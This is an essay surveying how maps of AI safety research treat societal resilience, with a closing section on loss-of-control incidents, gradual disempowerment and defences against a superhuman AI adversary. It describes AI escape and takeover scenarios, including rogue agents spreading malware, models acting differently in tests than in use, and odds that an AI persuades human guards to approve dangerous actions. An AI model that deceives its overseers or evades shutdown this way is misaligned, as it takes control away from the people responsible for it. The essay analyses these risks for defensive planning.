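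OpenAI's Daybreak for Frontline Defenders is aimed more directly at this problem. In September 2026, OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its cybersecurity tools, training and technical support, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The programme starts with American water utilities, electric grid operators, state and local governments, community banks and nonprofits. These organisations mostly run software that other people wrote, so they need help installing patches and watching for intruders more than they need lists of new flaws. How much the $1 billion helps will depend on whether a small water utility, for example, has anyone with the time to use what OpenAI is offering.

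Installing updates faster is also risky, because it leaves less time to test them. In 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software spread widely before anyone stopped it. A utility that skips testing is less exposed to attack but more likely to be shut down by a faulty update. It can limit both risks by updating a few machines first, waiting a day and then updating the rest, as long as the first few are similar enough to the others to reveal a problem.

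Some protections don't depend on patches. Anthropic advises organisations to require a second proof of identity at login, choose safer default settings and keep detailed logs so that they can spot an intruder. These established measures help most where patching is slow, because they still work while the flaw remains.

### Biological defence

Rosalind Biodefense is OpenAI's biological counterpart to its cyber programme. Early access should help defenders in biology too, for example by speeding up vaccine design, but the buffer needs to be longer because biological defences take longer to deploy than software patches. A vaccine needs testing, manufacturing and delivery, and cleaner indoor air requires new equipment in buildings.

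In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already started for models that help novices make known pathogens. OpenAI had written that its Deep Research system was close to providing meaningful help of that kind. Open-weight models have since overtaken that system in general ability, so this buffer may already have ended. However, general ability is only a rough guide to what a model can do in a laboratory, and developers who filter biological material out of their training data may have lengthened the buffer.

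With so little time, it makes sense to prepare defences that work against many pathogens, including ones that nobody has identified. Toner suggests a universal flu vaccine, antivirals that work against many viruses, stockpiles of protective equipment and better systems for detecting outbreaks. Buterin particularly emphasises clean air. In his story set in 2042, filters and ventilation slow the spread of a new virus before most people respond to it. People then contain it by wearing masks and staying home when infected.

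In a simple case where each infected person would infect two others, people have to prevent half of those infections to stop the outbreak from growing. If air filters already prevent 30% of them, each person infects 1.4 others, and masks and isolation have to prevent only about 29% of the remaining infections. The filters work even if nobody has recognised the virus yet, but someone has to install them before the outbreak, and fitting out a country's schools and offices would take much longer than seven months.

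## How existing maps place societal resilience

Air filters and faster software patches can both reduce the harm people do with AI, but many maps of AI safety research have a category for only one of them, or for neither. Mapmakers usually state their scope in a few sentences near the beginning, but the headings don't always match that statement, so readers have to compare the two to find out where work on society belongs.

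### Systemic safety in 2021

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) was an early map that explicitly included part of the outer layer. It divided safety research on machine learning (ML), in which computers learn from data, into four problems. The first three were robustness, which means withstanding attacks and unusual events; monitoring, which means spotting hazards such as misuse or hidden flaws in a model; and alignment. The fourth was systemic safety, which uses ML to reduce dangers in the surroundings where people run AI systems.

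The first of the paper's two examples of systemic safety is cyberdefence. AI systems run alongside ordinary software, so someone who breaks into that software may gain control of the AI. Hendrycks and colleagues also worried that models trained for hacking would let many more people attack infrastructure such as power grids. They wanted researchers to build programs that detect intruders, find flaws in code, predict the next phase of an attack and eventually write patches. At the time, they found very little research on using deep learning for cybersecurity.

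The other example, which they called speculative, was helping political leaders and military commanders make better decisions. Nuclear weapons worked reliably during the Cold War, but misunderstandings still brought the world close to disaster several times. An AI system might help in a crisis by forecasting events or raising considerations that people would otherwise miss. Researchers could test its forecasts on important past events, using only data from before each event. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that officials might rely on such a tool too much, or take more risks because of it.

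Projects qualify for this map by their method. The paper limits ML safety to work within ML that aims to make the technology's use more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and rare, extreme events. A spam filter that learns from millions of emails could therefore qualify, but a bank's rule that delays large transfers couldn't, even if it prevented more fraud. Hendrycks and colleagues considered policy work integral to safe deployment but concentrated on ML because they expected most of their readers to be ML researchers. They also said their list was incomplete and suggested that auditing tools for regulators might belong under systemic safety.

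Systemic safety differs somewhat from societal adaptation because it covers protecting AI systems from dangers that could make them fail or lead people to misuse them, as well as protecting the world from AI. For instance, securing the computers that hold a private model and detecting an AI-assisted break-in at a power company both fit under cyberdefence in the 2021 map. Bernardi and colleagues would call the first capability-modifying, because it keeps the model from spreading, while the second is adaptation.

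Some later maps had a narrower scope. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) covered technical ways to reduce the risks of general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks. It left out political, legal and social measures, though it described them as equally important. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues, who write the later reports in that series, were sorting resilience measures by whether they help society resist, absorb, recover or adapt.

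### The Singapore Consensus in 2025 and 2026

The *Singapore Consensus* changed in a similar way between its two editions. It lists research priorities from meetings that Singapore organises for scientists, AI companies and government bodies. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) came out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 people. It covers only technical safety research, mainly on general-purpose AI, and excludes research on AI policy.

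The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities sorts research into risk assessment, development and control. Control covers what people do with a system after building it, and societal resilience is the last of its three subsections, only one paragraph long. That paragraph calls for research on how to protect economic, biological and information security infrastructure from disruption and misuse involving AI, how institutions and norms could adapt to AI systems that act on their own, and how to coordinate the response to accidents and misuse.

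The 2025 edition classed societal resilience as a form of control, which it defined as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where necessary so that it behaves as desired. This was an odd fit, because a resilience measure such as a stockpile of vaccines doesn't change how any AI system behaves. The edition made room for resilience by extending control from a single AI system to the "ecosystem" of AI models, users and hardware around it, and then to society.

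The 2026 edition, published in July, makes societal resilience a fourth pillar, equal in rank to the other three. It justifies the change by citing the growing frequency of misuse and malfunctions as evidence that preventing harm isn't enough. It reports especially fast growth in cyberattacks and in sexual images made without the subject's consent. It also argues that nobody can rely on prevention alone once a model's weights are public.

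The pillar has three parts: ecosystem monitoring, incident response, and infrastructure and institutions for AI agents. The 2025 edition already included much of this under "control".

| Topic | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Watching users for signs of misuse | Control: monitoring of AI systems | Resilience: ecosystem monitoring |
| Tracing how people use AI | Control: ecosystem monitoring | Resilience: ecosystem monitoring |
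| Tracing where AI models and AI-generated content came from | Control: ecosystem monitoring | Resilience: ecosystem monitoring |
| Tracking AI hardware | Control: ecosystem monitoring | Resilience: ecosystem monitoring |
| Verifying the identity of AI agents online | Control: ecosystem monitoring | Resilience: infrastructure for AI agents |
| Sharing reports of serious incidents | Control: ecosystem monitoring | Resilience: incident response |
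| Preparing for emergencies | Control: intervention in AI systems | Resilience: incident response |
| Protecting biological and information security | Control: societal resilience | Resilience: incident response |

Only the last row was under societal resilience in 2025. All of ecosystem monitoring has since moved there from control, along with some work on individual AI systems.

User monitoring is the most surprising of these moves, because the company that provides the AI does the monitoring. Suppose a company checks its customers' requests for signs of a cyberattack and also runs a filter that blocks unsafe answers. The 2025 map puts both measures under control. The 2026 map keeps the filter there but moves the check on customers to societal resilience. Suspending a suspicious account, though, is classed as capability-modifying.

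The stated reason for including ecosystem monitoring is that it is a foundation of resilience, because it helps people hold others to account and govern AI with better information. Similarly, the adaptation cycle of Bernardi and colleagues begins with identifying the risks. However, knowing who is using a dangerous model doesn't by itself make a hospital harder to hack.

The pillar includes new material on how AI companies use their best models before releasing them, which now opens the section on ecosystem monitoring. Companies use these models to develop the next ones and even to check their safety, while outsiders see little of this. The section suggests secure ways for outside authorities to follow the most important internal uses. It also calls for measures of how much AI research is done by AI, and of whether automated safety work is keeping up with automated work on capabilities.

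The part on AI agents covers verifying their identities, and also calls for researchers to design reputation systems, contracts and markets that reward agents for behaving well as they start to buy, sell and negotiate. It expresses doubt that existing institutions will adopt such designs quickly enough.

Like its predecessor, the 2026 edition excludes research on AI policy. Yet some of its goals for resilience are not technical in the way that training a model is. One is better public AI literacy, including people's ability to avoid propaganda, scams and fake content made with AI. Others involve government preparations for AI-enabled terrorism, and procedures for companies and governments to report incidents.

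These goals fit the scope statement if it excludes only studies of policy, and not practical measures that researchers can develop and test. A trial of whether a course helps people recognise scams would then be in scope. But the paper never makes this distinction, and it is hard to apply to the section on AI agents, which covers institutions that would punish agents for breaking laws or norms, because designing those institutions looks a lot like policy research.

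The scope statement excludes work that may matter a great deal, by the authors' own account. They write that researchers had known for years how to prevent some of the prominent incidents of the past year, but market incentives weren't enough to make it happen. A study of how to give companies better incentives would be policy research, so the map would leave it out.

The 2026 edition also regroups its priorities by policy area, which partly makes up for the rigid pillars. For biological and chemical security, it combines tests of how much a model helps an attacker (from the risk assessment pillar), filters that keep dangerous material out of training data (from development), and screening of DNA orders (from resilience). A funder interested in pandemics could use this list without deciding which pillar DNA screening belongs to.

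### Maps with a narrower scope

A postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic research group, wrote *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*. It sorts work by research area rather than by type of threat or stage in a model's life. Seven of its eight headings, including alignment, security and interpretability (the study of how models work internally), mainly cover AI models and the systems built from them.

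The eighth heading, "Socio-Technical Factors", covers fairness, user interfaces, collaboration between people and AI, and societal impact. A note under it says the map is of "technical AI safety", not all "beneficial AI" research. The map treats these topics only briefly because people associate them less with safety, but it describes them as definitely relevant to it.

The boundary therefore depends on what people in the field usually call safety, which leaves resilience without a clear place. The security heading covers attacks on models and model theft, so a tool that protects a hospital from AI-assisted hackers doesn't fit there. It could perhaps go under societal impact, where the author mentions climate, democracy and economics. DNA screening isn't on the map, although nothing in the note rules it out.

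Arb Research's third review, which mostly covers the year to 30 November 2025, is more explicit about what it omits. Its omissions include misuse, policy, resilience and automated cybersecurity. It defines its subject as technical work to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects. Under this definition, AI-written phishing isn't a safety problem, because the scammer intends the harm.

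The review's boundary is looser in practice. It includes work on stopping people from removing the safeguards of open-weight models, and tests of whether a model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Both are largely about misuse. Another category covers efforts to align things larger than a single AI system, including institutions that use AI and whole economic systems. A project to keep people in charge of a government agency that relies on AI might therefore qualify only if its authors called it alignment rather than resilience.

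### What a developer includes

Google DeepMind's map, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), is a plan for what one company should do. It discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as an AI system at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. It covers only severe harm, meaning incidents that would significantly harm humanity.

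Shah and colleagues identify four sources of such harm but plan for two: misuse, and misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. They leave out honest mistakes by AI systems because they expect ordinary safety engineering to prevent most severe cases. They also exclude "structural risks", which arise from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact. Changing one person's behaviour or one system's safeguards wouldn't have prevented these harms. Reducing structural risks often requires new norms or institutions, which are hard for a developer to create. The plan also leaves out governance, although they consider it at least as important as the technical work.

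The chapter on misuse does include an outer layer, in a section of less than a page on "societal readiness", which means using AI to strengthen society's defences. Developers could work with power companies to patch the companies' software, and could help search wastewater for genetic sequences that are multiplying rapidly, a possible early sign of a pandemic. Another suggestion is a version of Community Notes for the whole internet.

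So this plan covers work on society if it uses AI to defend against misuse, which excludes a vaccine stockpile. Gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, a case Bernardi and colleagues discuss, would probably be a structural risk and therefore out of scope. The focus on misuse is also narrower than it needs to be, since a well-patched power grid is harder for a misaligned AI system to break into, too.

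One of the plan's examples fits its own scope badly. Shah and colleagues suggest tools against scams, which happen constantly, but they exclude crashes of self-driving cars because they say a harm that happens regularly isn't severe. They may be thinking of manipulation on a much larger scale, since they list these tools as a defence against "persuasion risks".

A developer can also help defenders by changing the model itself. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab, a company that releases open-weight models, invites researchers to test whether further training can improve a model's defensive skills, such as detecting attacks, while barely improving offensive ones, such as exploiting flaws. This might shift the offence-defence balance, but it is capability-modifying. The company lists the idea under making models safer to release openly.

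### Model safety inside resilience

The 2026 *Singapore Consensus* treats resilience as one part of safety research, while the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit linked to OpenAI, treats the safety of AI models as one part of resilience. In *Resilience in the age of AI* (2026), Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, defines AI resilience as "the ecosystem approach required to mitigate the risks of AI", with the aim of letting society benefit from AI as much as possible.

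The programme starts with four areas. Bio-resilience covers defences against engineered pandemics, including protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. Cyber-resilience will concentrate on important organisations that can't afford to defend themselves as well as large companies do. The third area, AI model safety, covers whether AI systems are truthful, reliable and aligned with what people want. The fourth is AI's effect on young people, starting with independent research that could guide families and schools.

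This definition counts almost anything that reduces the risks of AI as resilience, including training a model to be honest. Zaremba says OpenAI's early team believed that making AI good for society depended mainly on solving alignment. He still calls alignment critical but now sees it as only one part of the task. The model safety area includes alignment research, independent institutions to evaluate models, and public infrastructure for checking that companies deploy them safely.

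Zaremba's historical examples combine the layers in the same way. People made fire less dangerous with fire-resistant materials, hydrants and professional fire departments. They made electricity safer with insulated wires, circuit breakers, safety codes and independent testing. Insulation is part of the electrical system, much as refusal training is part of an AI model, whereas a fire department responds after a fire has started. Zaremba doesn't need to separate the two kinds of protection because he isn't trying to isolate the effect of either one.

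Zaremba's definition of resilience is broader than the foundation's resilience programme. He counts AI's economic effects as part of resilience, but the foundation handles them in a separate programme because the economic transition is so large. Elections and disinformation are also outside the four initial areas. Zaremba chose areas with large near-term risks where the work could have an immediate impact, and he plans to add others.

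The OpenAI Foundation's home page describes the programme more narrowly, as "supporting practical technical solutions". That fits patching tools and air filters, but it is a poorer fit for research on how chatbots affect children's development, because such research may lead to advice for parents rather than new technology.

### The maps compared

The table summarises what each map says about its scope and what happens to work on society as a result.

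| Map | Stated scope | Societal work it includes | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | ML research that makes adopting ML more beneficial | ML tools that make the surroundings of AI systems safer | Policy, and defences that don't use ML |
| *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, 2024 | Technical ways to reduce the risks of general-purpose AI | Technical measures only | Political, legal and social measures |
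| *Singapore Consensus*, 2025 | Technical safety research, mainly on general-purpose AI | One paragraph on resilience, under control | AI policy research |
| *Singapore Consensus*, 2026 | Same as in 2025 | A full pillar, including ecosystem monitoring and AI literacy | AI policy research, though some goals come close to it |
| *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* | "Technical AI safety", not all "beneficial AI" | A short list of socio-technical topics | Most resilience work, which has no heading |
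| Arb Research, 2025 | Technical work against large unintended harm from future AI systems | Some work on institutions, as alignment | Most misuse, policy, resilience, automated cybersecurity |
| Shah and colleagues, 2025 | Severe harm from misuse and misalignment | AI tools that defend society against misuse | Structural risks, governance, less severe harm |
| Zaremba, 2026 | Reducing the risks of AI throughout society | Biological and cyber defence, research on young people | Economic effects, which have their own programme |

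An AI tool that patches a water utility's software would count as systemic safety in the 2021 map and as societal resilience in both editions of the *Singapore Consensus*. Google DeepMind would list it under misuse, the OpenAI Foundation would list it under cyber-resilience, and Arb Research would leave it out. Only the 2026 *Singapore Consensus* has a clear place for school lessons on spotting fake videos.

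## Whether societal resilience belongs on a map of technical safety research

Mapmakers disagree about where such work belongs partly because they use different tests for what to include, which they rarely state. Five plausible tests are the work's aim, its methods, what it changes, who does it, and whether people would do it without any concern about AI. These tests often lead to different conclusions about the outer layer.

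### Five tests of membership

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the aim test. They count a research project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They reach this definition by asking which concept of AI safety would be most useful. They think a good concept explains what typical projects in the field have in common and helps to reduce harm.

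They reject a methods test, under which work counts only if it uses the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely each one is. That test would exclude both theoretical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power and proposals to license AI models according to the computing power used to train them. People in the field treat both as AI safety.

Their argument works better for explaining the field than for reducing harm. They imagine a research community that ranks projects only by how much harm each would prevent, and conclude that it would prevent more harm than one that ignores some of the projects. This is almost true by definition, but a real community with a broad remit might drift towards whatever is easiest to fund or publish.

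A third test is based on what the work changes. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* defines AI safety as the property of an AI system that avoids causing unintended harm even when its inputs, goals or conditions of use are uncertain. By that definition, work would belong on the map if it makes an AI system safer. This excludes nearly all of the outer layer by definition, because societal adaptation holds AI capabilities fixed. A mapmaker can apply the test consistently, but it can't show that the boundary is in the right place.

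A map can also be limited to work by AI developers and deployers, which suits a company planning its own research. But whether a project belongs on the map then depends on who runs it. A patching tool would be included if OpenAI built it, but not if a university built the same tool.

The last test is whether people would do the work anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to applying it in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect bioterrorists to find some use for language models, but say this doesn't make bioterror an AI risk, just as using the internet doesn't make it an internet risk. Restricting access to dangerous materials works against terrorists whether or not they use a chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor would be glad if AI made governments act on neglected problems such as pandemic prevention, but they oppose relabelling old risks as AI risks and then favouring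 remedies specific to AI.

### Six cases

The table applies the tests to six kinds of work. A "yes" always counts in favour of putting the work on the map. "Technical" here means using engineering, computing or natural science. Agent identity systems give AI agents credentials that websites and other agents can check.

| | Meant to reduce harm from AI? | Technical methods? | Changes an AI system? | Done by AI companies? | Depends on concern about AI? |
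|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity systems | Usually | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| AI that finds software flaws | Sometimes | Yes | No | Often | Partly |
| DNA synthesis screening | Sometimes | Yes | No | No | Mostly not |
| Indoor air cleaning | Sometimes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Media literacy | Sometimes | No | No | Rarely | Partly |
| Unemployment insurance | Rarely | No | No | No | No |

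Many entries in the aim column are "sometimes" because people do the same work for different reasons. Zaremba includes air cleaning in the OpenAI Foundation's programme because AI could help someone engineer a pandemic, but a school might buy the same equipment to reduce absences from flu. The aim test therefore has to be applied to individual projects rather than whole topics. Even for a single project, it can be unclear whose aim counts, since an engineer may care only about flu while her funder cares about engineered viruses.

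The tests give the most conflicting results for AI that finds software flaws. AI companies build much of it, using machine learning, but it improves ordinary software. Results for agent identity systems are mixed for a different reason: a credential belongs to the agent but is useful only if websites check it, so the work changes both the AI system and its surroundings. Online shops would also want to know which customer an agent represents even if nobody thought AI was dangerous.

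The "would people do it anyway" test is too strict, because it would remove work that nearly everyone considers central. Companies would train models to follow instructions even if nobody worried about safety, since customers won't pay for models that don't. The test is better suited to estimating how much difference a grant would make.

Media literacy and unemployment insurance fail the methods test, even when AI is the reason for pursuing them. If a government doubled its unemployment payments solely because of AI, that would still be social policy.

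The phrase "technical AI safety research" is a strong guide to which tests matter. "AI safety" refers to the work's aim, and "technical" to its methods. "Research" adds the condition, not covered by any of the five tests, that the work produces new knowledge or tools. Measuring how well a filter removes viruses is research, while installing filters in a school is not. The phrase doesn't require the work to change an AI system or a developer to do it. A mapmaker can add those limits for a particular audience, but should say so.

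### The argument for inclusion

The case for putting some of the outer layer on the map has three premises:

1. A map of ways to reduce AI risk should cover the whole causal path from building an AI system to someone suffering harm.
2. Some points on that path lie outside the developer's reach.
3. Some of the work at those points is technical research that reduces the risk.

It follows that a map of technical research on reducing AI risk should include some work outside AI developers.

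Most of the disagreement is about the first premise, which depends on what the map is for. A student choosing a topic in machine learning can use a map that covers only work on AI models, but a funder comparing ways to prevent a biological attack needs one that also covers work outside them.

Some risks also offer few chances to act early. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one in which AI gradually takes over people's jobs until they can't afford to live, although no single AI system causes the disaster. Much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, by controlling how AI enters society and ensuring people's needs are met. A map that covers only what developers can do would therefore include almost nothing that addresses this risk.

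The second premise is hard to dispute, since a developer can't recall an open-weight model or hold a suspicious bank transfer. DNA screening software and tools that find software flaws are good examples for the third. The words "that reduces the risk" are necessary because research can be technical and concern the right point on the path without helping, as with a detector for fake videos that fails on the newest video models.

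The conclusion covers only part of the layer, including screening software but not a law that makes DNA sellers use it. It also leaves out prison sentences for scammers, compensation for victims and rerunning an election, all of which Bernardi and colleagues count as adaptation. A mapmaker who wants to include these can drop "technical" from the map's title. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument would support that, since it concerns AI safety as a whole, in which they include many governance proposals.

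### Keeping out the rest of public safety

Almost every protective service can prevent or reduce harm from some AI system. Hospitals treat people hurt in AI-assisted attacks, and fire departments put out fires the attacks cause. If this were enough to include a service on a map of AI safety, the map would become one of public safety and be too broad to be useful.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini discuss a related worry, that their definition is so broad as to be trivial. They reply that it excludes several kinds of work on AI and ethics, including work on whether people who govern by means of AI have a right to that power and work on using AI to help people flourish. These exclusions show that the definition has limits. But the excluded work is all about AI, so the reply doesn't answer the objection that the map would include much more work that is mostly about things other than AI.

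The aim test helps a little, since few firefighters are trying to reduce harm from AI, but it is easy to declare an aim. Harding and Kirk-Giannini use this point against people who limit AI safety to future catastrophes, since two papers could report similar experiments and only the one that mentions future systems would count. Their own test has the same weakness, because a ventilation researcher can qualify by adding a sentence about AI to a grant application.

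A stricter rule would include work only if AI changes what the researchers have to do. Detecting phishing emails that an AI system has tailored to each recipient would qualify, as would screening for DNA sequences that someone has used AI to disguise. Work on standard air filters wouldn't, because the filters work the same way whether or not someone used AI to design the virus.

This rule keeps the map to a manageable size, but it leaves out some of the most useful measures, because a defence that works regardless of AI is often a very good one. Anyone who adopts the rule should tell readers that an omitted measure may deserve more money than a listed one.

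### Work that other fields already do

Biosecurity, cybersecurity, education and labour economics have their own journals and standards of evidence, and their researchers know what people have already tried. An AI safety researcher who adds DNA screening to a map may list a handful of projects and miss the rest.

One answer is that a project can belong to several fields, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow. They also point out that a field's boundaries affect who counts as an expert and whom governments consult. By that reasoning, listing air cleaning under AI safety could lead a government to ask AI researchers about ventilation, so the map would need to direct readers to ventilation experts.

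The objection that this work belongs to other fields is much weaker for the work that AI has made necessary. Economists have studied unemployment insurance for generations, but agent identity is a newer problem. Specialists in computer security, payments and law each know part of it, but nobody needed to check the identity of AI agents until people started using them to act on their behalf.

### Resilience spending and the public's burden

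Simons and colleagues warn that "resilience" could become an empty buzzword, and note that technology companies already use it to promote their philanthropy and oppose regulation. If a map counts resilience as AI safety, a company could report spending on air filters as safety spending while doing less to make its models safe, leaving the public to cope with the results.

The OpenAI Foundation's funding figures do not separate out the money for making AI models safer. Zaremba writes that the foundation is finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, a programme that covers model safety and biological defence. It also plans to invest a combined $25 billion in the years ahead in AI resilience and in life sciences and curing disease.

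That doesn't show that anyone is shifting a burden. Simons and colleagues cite an argument by Bengio and colleagues that individual organisations invest too little in resilience because its benefits are spread so widely. Money from a company or its foundation may therefore fill a gap.

Leaving resilience off the map wouldn't prevent "safety-washing". Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a narrow definition of safety makes it easier, because a company can talk about distant catastrophes while resisting effective rules. A better safeguard is to report spending on models and spending on society separately, and to record who pays and who has to do the work. If a company then cuts $10 million from model testing and spends $10 million on air filters, the cut will still be visible.

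### AI systems that escape human control

The most serious objection is that societal measures fail against an AI system that has escaped human control and is more capable than its opponents. *Option control* describes the hypothesis behind the strongest version of this objection, which is that only another superintelligent agent can stop a superintelligent agent from having a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to take over. If that is true, safety would depend on AI systems' goals or on having a friendly system at least as powerful, and measures such as hospital backups would make little difference.

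This objection is much stronger for some kinds of lost control than for others. An AI agent may do limited damage before its developer stops it. People may also lose influence slowly, over many years, without any AI system disobeying. The extreme case is a superhuman adversary that resists attempts to stop it.

### Limited incidents

Limited incidents have already happened. Common Dreams, a news site, reports that OpenAI disclosed "an unprecedented cyber incident" involving its own models. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability internally and had made them less likely to refuse such tasks. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and worked with OpenAI on the incident, said that no single company will solve AI safety.

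Governments have begun to plan for AI emergencies. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examines how the US government could detect and prepare for urgent threats from AI, including loss of control. It borrows from counterterrorism and pandemic planning, where experts also have to prepare without knowing exactly what will happen. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior American officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

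Emergency plans need a threshold for when to respond, but Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear one for losing control of an AI system. Experts also don't agree on the best warning signs. Detection relies on tests and monitoring by developers, with few independent checks, and a model may behave differently in tests than in use. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, distinguish three degrees of loss of control to help officials set priorities, and concentrate on "extrinsic" factors, those outside the model.

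Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) covers how to respond to an incident already under way. It distinguishes accidents from adversarial incidents, in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control. For accidents, it proposes circuit breakers, which cut a connection automatically and are easy to reset. It proposes escalation for adversarial incidents, with officials authorising increasingly severe steps and keeping each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

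| Severity | Circuit breakers for accidents | Escalation against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 (up to one data centre) | Automatic off switches, required human checks | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems |
| Class 1 (serious limits on infrastructure) | Emergency shutdowns of AI across industries, splitting up national networks | Cutting networks and access to computing power |
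| Class 2 (widespread shutdown) | Shutdowns coordinated across countries | Shutting down power and production |

Stock exchanges, power grids and nuclear reactors already have circuit breakers of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part and which led to new limits on trading. A trading halt gives people time to find out what went wrong, whatever the software's objective was.

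Gruetzemacher wants a circuit breaker to disconnect the system if the breaker fails or someone tampers with it. That is sensible if leaving the system running is more dangerous than shutting it down. However, it also lets an attacker shut down a service by tampering with its breaker, which could be disastrous in a hospital.

Class 0 fits awkwardly with the rest of Gruetzemacher's framework. He limits the framework to cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, yet Class 0 includes incidents that a developer can easily stop alone. Ordinary resilience may help most in these milder incidents. In his example, a rogue agent in a data centre spreads malware that exploits many unknown flaws. The developer shuts down the agent, but the malware is still on other people's computers, and patches and backups help just as they would after an attack by a human.

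### Slow loss of influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control even if every AI system did what its owner asked. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Labour receives about 60% of US economic output. Companies need workers, and they make the things workers want to spend their wages on. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have a reason to listen to people.

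If AI does most of the work, those reasons weaken. Companies that insist on close human oversight may lose out to companies that don't, and countries face similar pressure from rivals. Even if people still vote, a government that no longer needs its citizens has less reason to respect their wishes. These changes can reinforce each other, for example when companies use profits from AI to lobby for rules that let them replace more people.

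Unemployment insurance shows why familiar resilience measures may not be enough. Benefits can support a household between jobs, but if most people lived permanently on government payments funded by AI profits, they would depend on the state, which would depend less on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because redistribution solves an economic problem by relying even more on the government to act in people's interests. They compare such governments to states that get their income from natural resources instead of taxes and become less responsive to their citizens. This doesn't always happen, since Norway stayed democratic after it became rich from oil, though it still taxes its citizens and needs their work.

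Circuit breakers are poorly suited to gradual disempowerment, though Gruetzemacher counts it as an accident and so as a case for using them. A trading halt works because prices fall suddenly and traders can manage without the market for an hour. If a country handed its tax system to AI over twenty years, no sudden event would trigger a circuit breaker, and by then there might be nobody left who knew how to run the system by hand.

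*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. These scenarios also depend on AI replacing people instead of giving them new jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, which would leave people and organisations in charge. The disagreement is largely about competition. Companies will want to keep human supervisors if they improve reliability, but if supervisors mainly slow companies down, Kulveit and colleagues are probably right that the pressure to remove them will grow.

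Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment. They suggest measuring it, for instance by tracking the share of major company decisions that AI systems make. Governments could also require human oversight or tax income from AI, but these would mostly be stopgaps, because they give up some of AI's benefits, which creates a motive to evade them. They also suggest developing AI delegates that argue faithfully for a person's interests.

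Some of the work on gradual disempowerment is technical research, and very little of it fits on a map limited to what AI developers do. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a strong reason to include societal resilience on the map, even though resilience measures such as stockpiles and spam filters do nothing to address it.

### A superhuman adversary

A superhuman adversary is a much harder problem. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, argue that even a superintelligent system would be bound by the limits of computation, information theory and physics. Gruetzemacher concludes that defenders don't have to outsmart such a system if they can base protections on limits it can't get around. For example, a hardware check could stop robots from working unless a station under human control regularly renewed their permission, and power plants could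 have physical off switches that no software can override.

He proposes that experts draw up an exhaustive list of the conditions that must hold for people to be able to regain control, and then secure each one. He acknowledges that this would be a huge, continuing task and that it isn't clear which organisation could manage it. It would also be hard to make the list exhaustive, and a superhuman adversary would need only one route that the experts didn't imagine.

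*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on Vermeer and Heitzenrater's work, points out that human attackers have already beaten some of the proposed safeguards. For example, the Stuxnet malware reached machines that their operators had kept off the internet. Encryption is little use if someone talks an employee into giving up the key. Checking and rechecking security could take years, which is too long if AI improves very quickly. An AI system might also invent weapons that nobody has prepared for.

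The commentary gives a more hopeful assessment of requiring several people to approve a dangerous action. If an AI system has a 10% chance of persuading any one guard and must persuade three who decide independently, its chance of success is 0.1%. But if an argument that works on one guard works on all of them, the chance stays near 10%. Even with three independent guards at each site, an AI system that tries 1,000 separate sites has about a 63% chance of succeeding at one or more. The precaution is worth taking, but its value depends heavily on how different the guards are and how many sites need protecting.

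Resilience can also help indirectly, by making drastic action less harmful. Gruetzemacher expects a shutdown of power or networks to do terrible damage to supplies of food, water and medicine, so leaders may hesitate until it is too late. As an invented example, suppose a rogue AI system would cause $50 trillion of damage, and shutting down the networks would certainly stop it but cost $8 trillion. Counting only money, the shutdown is worthwhile if the chance of the disaster is above 16%. If food reserves and offline payment systems cut the cost to $3 trillion, the threshold falls to 6%. Leaders who think the chance is 10% would then act instead of waiting. They would also act on more false alarms, though each one would cost less.

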